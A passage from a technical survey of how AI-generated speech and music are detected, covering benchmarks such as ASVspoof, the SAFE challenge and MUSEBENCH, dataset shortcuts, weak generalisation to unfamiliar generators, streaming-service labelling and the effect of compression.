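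The 2017 edition of the ASVspoof challenge dealt with replayed recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes the next edition, which brought back synthetic speech, now from neural generators. That challenge attracted 63 teams, and more than half of them beat the organisers' two baseline detectors. The 2021 edition added a track for compressed deepfakes and had over a million clips in total, but Sun and colleagues note that its microphones, codecs and rooms were still fairly controlled.

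*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) made the test considerably harder. Its genuine speech came from a collection of more than 4,000 speakers using many different devices, whereas earlier editions used about 100 people recorded in an echo-free room. One group of contributors built generators, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second group could then tune its own generators to evade the stand-ins. Some of the fake clips also went through filters designed to mislead detectors. The training set contained 8 kinds of attack, the development set another 8, and the final test 16 more, although some of those 16 were modified versions of attacks from the development set.

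RawNet2 and AASIST, which were among the best detectors in earlier editions of ASVspoof, had equal error rates of 36.04% and 29.12% as baselines on ASVspoof 5. The best team that used only the organisers' training data reached 8.61%. Among teams that could also use outside data and pretrained speech models, the best reached 2.59%. Most of the leading entries in that group used self-supervised models.

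The organisers ranked teams by a cost that weighs the two kinds of error:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine clips flagged) + (share of synthetic clips passed)

The 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of clips are synthetic and that passing a synthetic clip is ten times as bad as flagging a genuine one, since 0.95 / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9. The winner of the open contest had a cost of 0.075 when its threshold was chosen afterwards to suit it. At the threshold set in advance from these assumptions, its cost was 1.0, because it passed every synthetic clip.

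This happened because the winner's scores lay between 0 and 1, while the threshold was meant for scores on a log scale. Rescaling the scores would fix the problem, but it would require labelled examples. A buyer could not tell from the detector's 2.59% equal error rate whether its scores needed rescaling.

### Shortcuts in the data

A detector can learn accidental differences between genuine and synthetic clips. King cites work by Müller and colleagues on ASVspoof 2019 and 2021, in which genuine clips tended to have significantly longer silences at the start and end than synthetic ones. A detector could do well on such data partly by measuring the silence. Other detectors used digital silence or telephone-line artefacts. In data from the Audio Deepfake Detection challenge, genuine and fake clips differed considerably in loudness.

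Detectors that rely on such cues fail when the cues change. Hua and colleagues defeated detectors that relied on digital silence by making two trivial changes to the clips. Removing the cues can also improve a detector. Another group's detector set a new best result on the 2019 test after the group trimmed the silence from its training data. The ASVspoof 5 organisers removed the silence from the start and end of every clip in their final test.

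These accidents make it harder to tell whether a detector has found a real trace. For example, the longer silences around genuine clips may partly explain why Tamiazzo and colleagues' detector relied so heavily on the quiet frames in ASVspoof 2019.

### What happens with unfamiliar speech

King considers speech from unseen generators the hardest problem in detection, and adds that it applies even to generators that don't produce very good speech. A crude generator can get past a detector simply because its faults are new. Selvarajan and colleagues list results that other researchers published for detectors on familiar and unfamiliar speech. In each row of this table, the design of the detector is the same:

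| Detector | Familiar speech | Unfamiliar speech |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, tested on the SpeechFake collection | 3.54% after training on SpeechFake | 23.78% after training on ASVspoof 2019 |
| wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier, trained on the EchoFake collection | 0.27% | 11.86% with new speakers, generators and replay conditions |
| TDAM, a detector of partly synthetic speech, trained on English | 0.29% on English | 27.49% to 36.13% on seven other languages |

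The figures are equal error rates, and they rise by a factor of about 7 to 125. In the last row, a change of language was enough to make the detector nearly useless, so detection depends on more than the generator.

Müller and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2022 with In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of celebrities. The detector RawNet2 has an equal error rate of about a third on it. In *Audio Deepfake Detection Using Temporal Coherence Analysis*, Norman and Barrington (2026) found a reason why a detector might do so badly on this collection.

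Their software cuts a recording into overlapping two-second segments and uses CLAP, a general-purpose audio model, to turn each segment into a list of numbers. It then calculates the similarity between every pair of segments, which gives N(N − 1)/2 values for N segments. The software summarises these values with 29 statistics, such as their average, spread and entropy, and a classifier uses the eight most informative ones.

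Between the training data and In-the-Wild, 21 of the 29 statistics reversed direction. In the training data, synthetic speech had lower entropy than genuine speech, by 0.68 on average. Norman and Barrington suggest that this is because the synthetic speech was too consistent. In the celebrity recordings of In-the-Wild, synthetic speech had higher entropy, by 0.20. This reversal would mislead a classifier that had learned to treat low entropy as a sign of synthesis.

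Norman and Barrington trained one of their five classifiers on the output of 84 text-to-speech systems. Its AUROC was 0.970 on similar data but 0.395 on In-the-Wild, where it usually scored genuine clips as more synthetic than fake ones. A weighted combination of all five had an equal error rate of 34.9%, even though they had chosen the weights using part of In-the-Wild. They also tried standard methods for adapting a classifier to new data, which shift the features so that their overall statistics match. These made the results worse, probably because they leave the learned direction of each feature unchanged.

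Some of the reversal may come from the choice of data. Several training sets took their genuine and synthetic clips from different collections, such as audiobook readings from LibriSpeech and synthetic speech from ASVspoof 2019, so the classifiers could have learned differences between the collections instead of differences between people and generators. The finding also concerns broad statistics about how a recording varies over time. A narrow trace, such as the spectral peaks from a decoder's strides, may be missing from a new generator's output but is unlikely to become a sign of genuine speech.

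Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a larger collection of material that people had encountered in practice. It was drawn from social media, deepfake detection platforms and crowdsourced submissions in 2024, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). Selvarajan and colleagues report that open-source detectors lost about 48% of their AUROC on its audio. If they started near 1, they would have fallen to just above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The best of eight commercial detectors did better, with an AUROC of 0.93, but still mislabelled about 11% of clips.

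Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains nothing from the newest generators. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) partly fills that gap with English and Spanish speech from ten systems, most of them released in 2025. Sharma and Wang tested eight existing detectors on it without retraining them. The best, a spectrogram network trained on ASVspoof 5, had an equal error rate of 28.98%. Four others had rates between 47% and 58%; random guessing would give 50%. The worst was AASIST2, a descendant of AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019, which usually scored synthetic clips as more genuine than real ones. Sharma and Wang suggest that it had learned features of its training data, such as silence patterns, that were missing or reversed in their dataset.

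No detector got below 41% on Seed-VC, a voice conversion system, perhaps because speech converted from a real performance has fewer faults to find.

Sharma and Wang also tested the detectors on compressed, noisy and otherwise altered clips, but they altered only the synthetic ones, which makes some of the results misleading. For example, adding white noise lowered the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 17.4%, most likely because the noise itself distinguished the synthetic clips from the genuine ones.

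### A blind test: the SAFE challenge

In most of these studies, researchers chose the detectors or knew the test data. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) kept the test data secret in their *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*. Teams uploaded their software, and the organisers ran it on computers without internet access. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions over about two months.

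The genuine speech came from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls, digitised cassettes, old radio and a dinner party, and covered six languages. The synthetic speech came from 13 text-to-speech systems. Each source and each system contributed 200 clips. Clips lasted 12 to 16 seconds on average, several times the four seconds that RawNet2 uses.

Software had to label every clip as real or generated. The organisers scored it by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of synthetic and genuine clips it labelled correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. They made the first task moderately hard by choosing material on which two existing detectors scored 0.83.

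There were three tasks. One used unaltered synthetic speech, another used synthetic speech after compression or other common processing, and the last used synthetic speech that the organisers had altered to evade detection. A team from the Politecnico di Milano came first in all three:

| Synthetic speech | Synthetic clips caught | Genuine clips passed | Balanced accuracy | Next-best team's balanced accuracy |
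|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79% | 95% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Processed | 67% | 93% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Altered to evade detection | 39% | 92% | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Even on unaltered speech, the winner missed about one synthetic clip in five. Another team caught 86% of the synthetic clips but also flagged 51% of the genuine ones as synthetic. The team argued that missing a fake usually does more harm than a false alarm, though that depends on how rare fakes are.

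The winner's results varied greatly between generators. Its balanced accuracy was 0.97 on the commercial service ElevenLabs, 0.71 on Zonos and 0.68 on Edge. Since it passed 95% of genuine clips, these figures imply that it caught about 99% of the ElevenLabs clips, 47% of the Zonos clips and 41% of the Edge clips. Trapeznikov and colleagues say that newer generators were the hardest to detect and that popular, longer-established ones were easier. HierSpeech, which is older but obscure, was also difficult, with a balanced accuracy of 0.76. This fits King's point that detection is harder when a generator is unfamiliar, as well as when it is good.

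Language mattered too. On the Arabic recordings, the winner's balanced accuracy of 0.62 implies that it flagged more than half of the genuine clips.

During the contest, a public leaderboard showed teams their scores on 10 of the 21 genuine sources and 7 of the 13 generators, without naming them. The winner's average balanced accuracy was about 0.91 on the generators included in the leaderboard and 0.82 on the hidden ones. The winner caught roughly 87% of synthetic clips from the first group and 70% from the second. Trapeznikov and colleagues call the gap "not drastic", and part of it comes from two of the hidden generators, Edge and Zonos.

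The feedback seems to have helped a great deal. The winner's first submission scored 0.52, and no team's first submission scored above 0.65. Some of these early entries may have had simple bugs. Still, a detector in real use would normally get no such feedback, so the early scores may show better than the final ones how these detectors perform on completely unknown material.

The processing task supports the idea that detectors rely on traces they have learned. Passing the synthetic clips through a neural codec often made them easier to detect. The winner's balanced accuracy was 0.87 on unaltered clips, 0.92 after Encodec and 0.95 after another codec, FocalCodec. Trapeznikov and colleagues explain this by the resemblance between these codecs and the decoders inside generators, which means the codec in effect added a trace the detectors had learned. Added noise lowered the score to 0.70, and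 the speech codec Opus, at 16,000 bits per second, lowered it to 0.69. The genuine clips were not processed, so the task measured detectors' reactions to the processing as well as their ability to recognise synthesis.

For the last task, the organisers used existing detectors to find the alterations that lowered detection the most. They chose car noise, added echo, re-recording from a loudspeaker, and a combination of the three. On the combination, the winner scored 0.58 and caught only about a quarter of the synthetic clips.

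### How much broader training helps

Detectors trained on more varied speech generalise better. Selvarajan and colleagues cite an experiment that tested a detector combining XLS-R with AASIST on ML-ITW, a collection of social media clips in 14 languages. The detector's equal error rate was 49.40% after training on ASVspoof 2019 and 27.65% after training on SpoofCeleb. According to *Teffic-Audio*, SpoofCeleb's training set has about 2.3 million synthetic clips from 10 generators, while the ASVspoof 2019 set has 22,800 from 6. The number of generators is similar, so the improvement probably came from SpoofCeleb's larger amount of speech and more varied recording conditions.

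The Amphion Team took this approach much further. Its training data combined 14 collections of real and fake speech with five of genuine speech only. Together they held about 4.6 million synthetic clips and 2.5 million genuine ones. To keep the largest collections from dominating, the team drew 1,000 clips from each known generator in every round of training, along with an equal total number of genuine clips spread evenly across their sources. It then applied one or two random alterations, such as added noise, echo, compression or lost data packets, to half of all clips.

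The resulting detector had an equal error rate of 1.454% over 14 test sets combined from the *Speech DF Arena* (2025) leaderboard, the lowest of any public system there. Many of the leaderboard's first 15 systems did well on particular collections but poorly on unseen ones. The detector's design was ordinary, and a version with only four of the 24 layers still reached 3.346%. The team found that the random alterations were a key factor in its performance under difficult conditions.

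The test data was less unfamiliar to the detector than it may seem, because ten of the 14 test sets belong to collections that also supplied training data. The clips were different, and often the generators were too, but the detector had probably learned something about the recordings in those collections. King raises a related concern about public test data in general. Developers train large models on speech gathered from the internet, so a test clip may end up in a model's training data unnoticed.

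Hidden tests avoid much of this problem. Selvarajan and colleagues report that their detector, ARCAS 290M, came first of 28 systems on the Podonos leaderboard, which uses recent voice clones and keeps the answers private, with an accuracy of 99.93%. They also tested it on the unreplayed clips in EchoFake, whose fakes come from 11 voice-cloning systems released between 2023 and 2025. It caught 99.84% of the fakes and passed 99.94% of the genuine clips. Four other commercial detectors on the *Speech DF Arena* leaderboard had equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5, so Neural Defend's result is not an outlier.

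These results show that a well-trained detector can catch nearly all clean, fully synthetic speech from many recent generators. The poor results in *VoxENES 2026* are consistent with this, since most of the detectors there had trained on much older or narrower data. The failures in the SAFE challenge are from 2025, and broader training has probably reduced some of them since.

But even ARCAS 290M has gaps that seem to come from missing training examples. Selvarajan and colleagues tested it on genuine speech that had passed through 31 neural codecs. It flagged every clip from 28 of them, but missed 253 of the 755 clips from the 24 kHz version of DAC. Another test used real recordings in which an AI speech editor had replaced a single word. The detector caught 31.0% of the clips from one editor and 36.6% from another. When the whole file had also passed through the editor's codec, it caught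 every one. The detector was evidently responding to traces of the codec, and an edit to one word leaves far fewer of them.

A *one-class* detector relies less on synthetic examples. It learns a tight boundary around genuine speech and flags anything outside it as suspicious. King describes one such detector as the best so far on the ASVspoof tests from 2019 and 2021, though its training still used synthetic clips, pushing them away from the boundary.

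Sharma and Wang tested a detector that had no synthetic training examples. It used a speaker-recognition model to measure how far each clip lay from the average of real speech. On text-to-speech, its equal error rate was 28.5%, the second lowest of their eight detectors. On voice conversion, it did no better than guessing, possibly because converted speech is based on a real performance and so lies too close to real speech for this kind of test.

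Even the best detectors have difficulty with audio from social media. On ML-ITW, ARCAS 290M caught 78.8% of the fakes and flagged 4.3% of the genuine clips. Its equal error rate ranged from 2.4% in Spanish to 28.7% in Portuguese. The platforms had compressed these clips, which often also had music or other edits added. Nobody knows which generators produced the fakes, so it is impossible to say how much of the difficulty comes from new generators and how much from processing.

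On a scale from 0 (genuine) to 1 (synthetic), the median score of the missed fakes was 0.007, so lowering the threshold would catch few of them without flagging many more genuine recordings.

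## How are AI-generated songs detected?

Music detectors can learn the same kinds of shortcut as speech detectors. If the genuine songs in a training set are mostly classical and the synthetic ones mostly rap and pop, a classifier may only learn to recognise classical music. It can also learn to rely on file formats. The song generator Riffusion, for example, exported every song as an MP3 at 192,000 bits per second. *Detecting Music Deepfakes Is Easy but Actually Hard* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2024) addressed both problems by making its synthetic examples from the genuine ones.

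### Training on copies of genuine songs

Researchers passed 25,000 genuine tracks through encoders and decoders and trained a classifier to tell the copies from the originals, which differed only in the traces left by this processing. They made nine copies of each track, including three with Encodec and three with DAC at different bitrates. The classifier, a small network with 1.6 million parameters, trained on equal numbers of originals and copies. It received nothing above 16,000 Hz, because MP3 conversion leaves its own traces there. The best version was 99.8% accurate.

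The method assumes that a decoder leaves the same traces in a newly generated song as in a copy of an existing one. In the 2025 version of the study, Afchar and colleagues checked this on 50 tracks that the open generator MusicGen generated from text descriptions. The classifier labelled 99.9% of 2,500 short excerpts correctly, so the assumption held. However, MusicGen uses Encodec, which was in the training data, so this did not test the classifier on an unfamiliar decoder.

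To test unfamiliar decoders, Afchar and colleagues retrained the classifier on one decoder at a time and tried it on the others. Training on Encodec at one bitrate worked well for Encodec at other bitrates, but a classifier trained on one family of decoders was usually close to 0% accurate on copies from another, whereas guessing would give 50%. The classifier had evidently learned to look for particular traces and call a track genuine when it found none. Extra training on the new decoder restored the accuracy. Afchar and colleagues compare maintaining such a detector to maintaining antivirus software.

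A developer also needs the decoder to make the copies. Suno and the later versions of Riffusion are closed, so nobody outside those companies can run genuine songs through their decoders. Anyone building a detector for Suno has to collect finished Suno songs instead, which have no genuine versions that differ only in lacking the decoder's trace.

### The peak detector

A decoder's strides fix the positions of its spectral peaks, so a much simpler detector can look for the peaks directly. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* describes one that starts with the song's average spectrum, subtracts the local minimum and keeps only the range from 5,000 to 16,000 Hz. The 48 kHz version of Encodec has peaks 150 Hz apart, and 73 of them lie in that range.

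The last step is a *logistic regression*, one of the simplest classifiers. If x_f is the height that remains at frequency f, the probability that the song is synthetic is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + Σ w_f x_f

Training chooses the constant b and one weight w_f for each frequency. Frequencies where the decoder puts a peak should get positive weights, and those in between should get negative ones. Suppose b is −2 and there are only two frequencies, 6,000 Hz with a weight of 2 and 6,075 Hz with a weight of −2. A song with a height of 3 at the first and 0.5 at the second would have z = 3 and p = 0.95. A song with 0.5 at both would have z = −2 and p = 0.12. The detector is essentially the correlator from the worked example, except that it learns the pattern from training songs.

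The researchers first repeated the test with copies of genuine songs, using each codec at its highest bitrate, where the copies are hardest to detect. The peak detector detected 99.68% of the copies made with DAC, 99.81% with Encodec and 99.97% with the decoder of Musika!, an open music generator. It correctly labelled 99.87% of the originals. The earlier network had performed about equally well with many more parameters.

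They then trained it on songs from Suno and Udio, taken from a public collection called SONICS. SpecTTTra, a much larger network developed alongside SONICS, provides a rough comparison. These are the shares of songs that each labelled correctly:

| Songs | In the training data? | Peak detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Other songs of the same kind | 99.97% | 99% |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
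| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% | 96% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.90% | 78% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.83% | 96% |

The peak detector generalised perfectly across versions of Suno, which suggests that Suno kept the same upsampling design from v2 to v3.5. It failed on Udio 32, which makes shorter songs than Udio 130, and the researchers suspect that Udio changed its decoder between the two. SpecTTTra caught 96% of the Udio 32 songs, so they must have contained some other trace.

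The 100% scores are less impressive than they look because the experiment had no matched copies. The genuine songs in SONICS are not public because of copyright, so the experiment used songs from the Free Music Archive instead. The genuine and synthetic songs therefore differed in style and history, not only in how they were made. All the audio was also sampled at 16,000 samples per second, which removes frequencies above 8,000 Hz, and the detector used only the range from 1,000 to 8,000 Hz.

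### Eleven detectors and ten generators

MUSEBENCH, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, allows a wider comparison. Its 361,166 tracks include 19,903 genuine ones and 179,224 from ten generators, and most of the rest are altered copies for testing detection after compression and editing. To keep detectors from relying on differences in musical style, they used software to describe each genuine track in words, then gave the descriptions to eight of the generators as prompts. The Suno and Udio songs came from SONICS, so the newest version of Suno in the benchmark is v3.5.

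They trained nine published detectors on 70% of the tracks. They then repeated the training ten times, leaving out one generator each time and testing on that one. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy:

| Detector | Input | Familiar generators, 10 s | Familiar generators, 30 s | Worst result on a left-out generator, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Spectrogram | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% (Udio) |
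| AST | Spectrogram | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% (Lyria RealTime) |
| ConvNeXt | Spectrogram | 99.8% | 99.9% | 79.5% (Lyria RealTime) |
| ViT | Spectrogram | 99.7% | 99.8% | 74.2% (Riffusion) |
| SpecTTTra | Spectrogram | 99.5% | 99.8% | 73.8% (Riffusion) |
| Peak detector | Spectral peaks | 97.6% | 99.1% | 51.0% (Lyria RealTime) |
| M5 | Waveform | 94.3% | 98.3% | 50.8% (Riffusion) |
| RawNet2 | Waveform | 82.3% | 93.1% | 48.8% (Riffusion) |
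| Q-SVM | 14 summary statistics | 68.9% | 76.9% | 46.6% (Stable Audio Open) |

On generators left out of its training, the peak detector scored at least 95% for MusicGen, MAGNeT, JASCO, Mustango and Suno, but it missed 93% to 97% of the tracks from Riffusion, Stable Audio Open and Lyria RealTime, and 61% of those from Udio. It never flagged more than 2.4% of the genuine tracks. Afchar and colleagues found the same pattern, in which an unfamiliar decoder makes a track look genuine.

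Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors transfer well between MusicGen, MAGNeT and JASCO because all three were trained on the same licensed music. For the peak detector, a shared decoder seems a more likely reason, because MusicGen and MAGNeT both use Encodec, and retraining a decoder on different music doesn't move its peaks.

The results for ResNet18 and AST suggest that unfamiliar generators are hardly a problem, but the matched copies showed the opposite. I would trust the matched copies more on this question.

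In MUSEBENCH, the genuine training and test tracks came from the same two collections and were not paired with the synthetic tracks. A network could therefore do well by learning what those two collections sound like. ResNet18 later flagged most of the genuine tracks from a third collection as AI-generated, which fits that explanation.

Longer excerpts helped every detector that had room to improve. The thirty-second test left out JASCO and Mustango because their clips are too short, but their absence can't explain why false positives fell from 31.6% to 10.7% for RawNet2 and from 9.9% to 2.3% for M5. Most gains were smaller than the worked example predicts. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, tripling the length should have cut the peak detector's average error from 2.4% to about 0.03%, but it fell only to 0.9%. RawNet2 came closer to the predicted error, with 6.9% against 5.4%.

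Liu and colleagues also sent 1,990 genuine and 4,500 synthetic tracks to two commercial detectors. Ircam Amplify had a balanced accuracy of 81.0%. It caught every track from MusicGen and Suno but missed 93% of those from Riffusion and 79% from Lyria RealTime. Resemble AI, whose main business is detecting fake speech, scored 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing, and missed 85% of the Suno songs. Neither company had trained its detector on MUSEBENCH, so comparing them with the research detectors is unfair, but their results may be a better guide to what a customer gets on unfamiliar music.

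### Lyrics, voices and musical structure

A detector that ignored the decoder's traces wouldn't need retraining when the decoder changed. In 2025, Frohmann and colleagues, including two of the Deezer researchers, published one such method, which detects AI songs from transcripts of their lyrics. Changing the decoder or compressing the audio doesn't affect the transcript as long as the software can still transcribe the singing.

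A detector that relies on lyrics has much less information to work with. At about one bit per character, a song with 250 words contains roughly 1,500 bits of text, and a repeated chorus adds almost nothing. Instrumentals have no lyrics, and a person can write the lyrics and generate only the music. Han, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Artifacts* that methods combining lyrics with speech features are sensitive to transcription errors.

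Han and colleagues built a detector, Sofia, around musical features instead. It runs each song through five existing networks. Two describe the voice, one describes effects such as those added in mixing, and two describe features of the whole song such as rhythm, harmony and the order of its sections. A further small network decides how much weight to give each description for that particular song. The combined description is

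h = Σ α_k ψ_k(f_k) + (1/n) Σ f_k

where f_k is the output of network k, ψ_k is a layer trained for that network, n is the number of networks, and the weights α_k add up to 1. A final layer turns h into a label.

They trained Sofia on the older Suno and Udio songs in SONICS and tested it on newer generators without retraining. For comparison, they used SpecTTTra and CLAM, a detector that looks for small mismatches between the voice and the accompaniment. These are the shares of songs that each labelled correctly:

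| Generator | SpecTTTra | CLAM | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Suno v5 | 22.9% | 69.6% | 83.2% |
| Suno v5.5 | 88.1% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Mureka v9 | 12.4% | 69.9% | 85.5% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 2.2% | 65.6% | 91.2% |

SpecTTTra detected songs from the generators of its time very well but was nearly useless on some newer ones. Songs from newer generators weren't always harder to detect, since all three detectors did better on Suno v5.5 than on v5.

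Sofia clearly generalises better, but it is less clear that musical structure is the reason. All five networks, including the speech detector RawNet2, take the recording as input, not a score, so their descriptions can include traces of the decoder. Testing whether Sofia still recognises an AI composition after musicians have performed it would separate the two explanations, but Han and colleagues didn't do this. They expect any fixed set of features to become outdated as generators improve.

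Detectors can learn to recognize songs from a new generator with very little data. Han and colleagues retrained only Sofia's final layers on a few songs from each of six recent generators and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of AI songs caught with the share of flagged songs that are AI-generated. With five songs per generator, the score was at least 96% on all six. With 50 songs, the score on Suno v5 rose from 80.2% to 98.6%. A well-maintained detector might therefore miss songs from a new public generator only briefly, but someone with a private generator could keep its songs out of the training data for much longer.

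### Songs that are only partly synthetic

A producer can put an AI voice over a real band, or rap over an AI backing track. Afchar and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a detector should score such a song 100% because some of it is synthetic, or report the synthetic share. They also warned that most classifiers are overconfident, and that an artist would struggle to contest a mistaken verdict of "99% fake" if the people involved didn't know this.

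Mixing also weakens the evidence. When unrelated sounds are mixed, their energies roughly add. Suppose a synthetic voice has a spectral peak with 2 units of energy and 1 unit at the frequencies around it, so the peak is 3 decibels high. If real instruments add 9 units at each of these frequencies, the mix has 11 units at the peak and 10 beside it. The peak is now only 0.4 decibels high, and it disappears whenever the voice stops.

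MUSEBENCH includes 9,887 tracks that Liu and colleagues call human-AI co-creations. They asked 31 professional musicians how to improve a set of human compositions, turned the comments into prompts, and used the prompts to remix these and similar tracks with a version of MusicGen. ResNet18 detected all of the remixes, but SpecTTTra missed 33.6%, the peak detector 36.8% and Ircam Amplify 39.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the human material dilutes the generator's traces. This explanation fits poorly with their method, because the generator produced the entire waveform of each remix. The peak detector had missed only 0.3% of ordinary MusicGen tracks, so something else about the remixes or their processing may have hidden the peaks.

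These remixes also differ from a song with a real band and a synthetic singer. The SingFake collection is closer to that case because it sets genuine and synthetic singing against real accompaniment. A detector could also split a song into voice and instruments and score each part. However, the separation software is usually a neural network itself, and Pons and colleagues found that such networks can add tones to the audio, so a genuine voice might look synthetic after separation.

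In the November survey that Wendel reported, 80% of respondents wanted labels on both AI-assisted and fully AI-generated music. According to Clubic's *Des labels IA bientôt sur Spotify, Apple Music et les plateformes* (2026), a coalition led by the record industry bodies RIAA and IFPI has proposed a separate label for each.

### What streaming services do

Deezer has published the most about detection in practice. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. In 2025, the peak detector's developers put the share at a fifth or more. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Deezer detected over 42 million such tracks and removed them from its recommendations. It has tagged more than 14 million albums since June 2025, and it plans to let users exclude AI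 music from searches before the end of 2026.

AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, meaning that the plays were faked to collect royalties. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that Deezer has begun deleting AI tracks used for this fraud, along with those that nobody has played for six months.

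Detection at this scale takes little computing power. On one high-end Nvidia chip, the slowest research detector in MUSEBENCH took 4.25 milliseconds per ten-second excerpt, and the peak detector took 0.063 milliseconds. If 90,000 AI tracks are half of a day's uploads, the slowest detector could check one excerpt from every upload in about 13 minutes.

Deezer's detector covers Suno, Udio and Riffusion. The company says it can add almost any similar generator if it has examples, and that it has made progress on detecting music without them. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim that it filters 99.9% of AI-generated music. Deezer can only measure that rate on songs whose origin it already knows, because nobody has a count of the AI tracks it missed among its uploads.

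Other estimates of the amount of AI music vary, partly because they count different things. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) puts it at a third of new uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (Euronews, 2026) cites a study that counted July 2026 releases that used AI, which may include songs made only partly with AI.

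Tidal also relies on detection, according to Clubic, and Europa Press' *IA en las plataformas de 'streaming' musical* (2026) describes its policy as a ban. Spotify depends more on people. It asks artists to declare their use of AI and lets users flag songs (Carman, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, 2026). Its "AI Persona" badges for artist profiles are due from mid-September (Gomez Sarmiento, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, 2026). Apple Music told the industry in August that it would add AI labels later in the year (Stereogum, *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs*, 2026).

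These systems still leave some prominent AI artists unlabelled. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, reports that artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue had no label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube. On Spotify, the artists may not have disclosed their use of AI. On Deezer and Tidal, either the detector missed the songs or they fell outside what the service counts as fully AI-generated.

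## What survives compression, re-recording and editing?

Most of the detectors described so far received audio in good condition. But a scam call reaches the listener through a phone network, a leaked recording may be a copy made by holding a phone to a loudspeaker, and songs on video platforms often play faster than the originals. According to the *data-processing inequality*, a result from information theory, applying the same processing to genuine and synthetic audio can't make them easier to tell apart.

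Suppose a phone line did make the two easier to tell apart. Anyone with the original files could then run them through a copy of that phone line and test the output. The best test on the originals is therefore always at least as good as the best test on the processed versions. In terms of total variation distance,

TV(after processing) ≤ TV(before processing)

For a small example, suppose that clips come in three kinds:

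| Kind of clip | Share of genuine clips | Share of synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|
| No spectral peaks | 80% | 20% |
| Peaks above 4,000 Hz only | 10% | 60% |
| Peaks below 4,000 Hz | 10% | 20% |

A detector that flags every clip with peaks catches 80% of the synthetic clips and flags 20% of the genuine ones, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.6. A phone line that removes everything above 4,000 Hz makes the first two kinds of clip identical. The same detector then catches 20% of the synthetic clips and flags 10% of the genuine ones, so the TV falls to 0.1 and the upper limit on any detector's AUROC falls from 0.92 to about 0.60.

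Reversible processing doesn't remove evidence that audio is AI-generated, because a detector can undo the processing first. Lossless compression is completely reversible, and speeding up a song is almost reversible.

The inequality limits the best possible detector, so a particular detector can still improve after processing. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) tested existing detectors on genuine and fake speech compressed in the same way. On the Fake-or-Real collection, AASIST's equal error rate fell from 44.13% to 15.49% after compression to 48,000 bits per second. The compression can't have added evidence, so it probably removed something that had been misleading AASIST.

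The inequality also doesn't apply to processing that affects only the real or only the synthetic audio, so passing only the synthetic clips through a neural codec could make them easier to detect in the SAFE challenge.

### What each channel keeps

Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, list the codecs that phone networks use. The table adds the other common channels, with settings from detection tests where bitrates vary:

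| Channel | Bits per second | Frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Landline (G.711 codec) | 64,000 | 300 to 3,400 Hz |
| 2G or 3G mobile call (AMR narrowband) | 12,200 | 300 to 3,400 Hz |
| 4G or 5G mobile call (AMR wideband, EVS) | 12,650 to 24,400 | 50 to 7,000 Hz |
| Messaging and internet calls (Opus wideband) | 16,000 in the SAFE challenge | Up to 8,000 Hz |
| Music files (MP3, AAC) | 128,000 in MUSEBENCH, often more | Usually up to about 16,000 Hz |

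A narrowband call removes the whole 5,000 to 16,000 Hz range that the peak detector for music uses. Of the 161 peaks that Encodec's decoder can produce at 24,000 samples per second, 42 fall inside the narrowband range and 93 inside the wideband range. A wideband call also removes the 7,200 to 8,000 Hz band, which two speech detectors relied on most in the muting tests.

A low bitrate also changes the sound within the frequencies that remain. G.711 uses 8 bits for each of its 8,000 samples per second, while AMR at 12,200 bits per second uses about 1.5 bits per sample, so it models the voice and keeps mainly what listeners need. Its output can sound clear but lose much of the fine detail, including phase errors. Calling software also often suppresses background noise, which may erase the faint echoes between words that some speech detectors rely on.

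Music files lose much less. At 128,000 bits per second, MP3 and AAC usually keep the frequencies where the peaks lie, but they store quiet sounds coarsely, which can blur weak peaks.

The features most likely to survive a phone call are pitch, timing and the broad resonances of the mouth and throat. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) tested 36 speech features across seven codec conditions. A classifier using all 36 had an equal error rate of 9.5% without a codec mismatch and 23.5% with one. The rate for a classifier using only four measurements of the lowest resonance rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it was less accurate to begin with. With a mismatch, the two classifiers were almost equally poor.

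### How much compression alone costs

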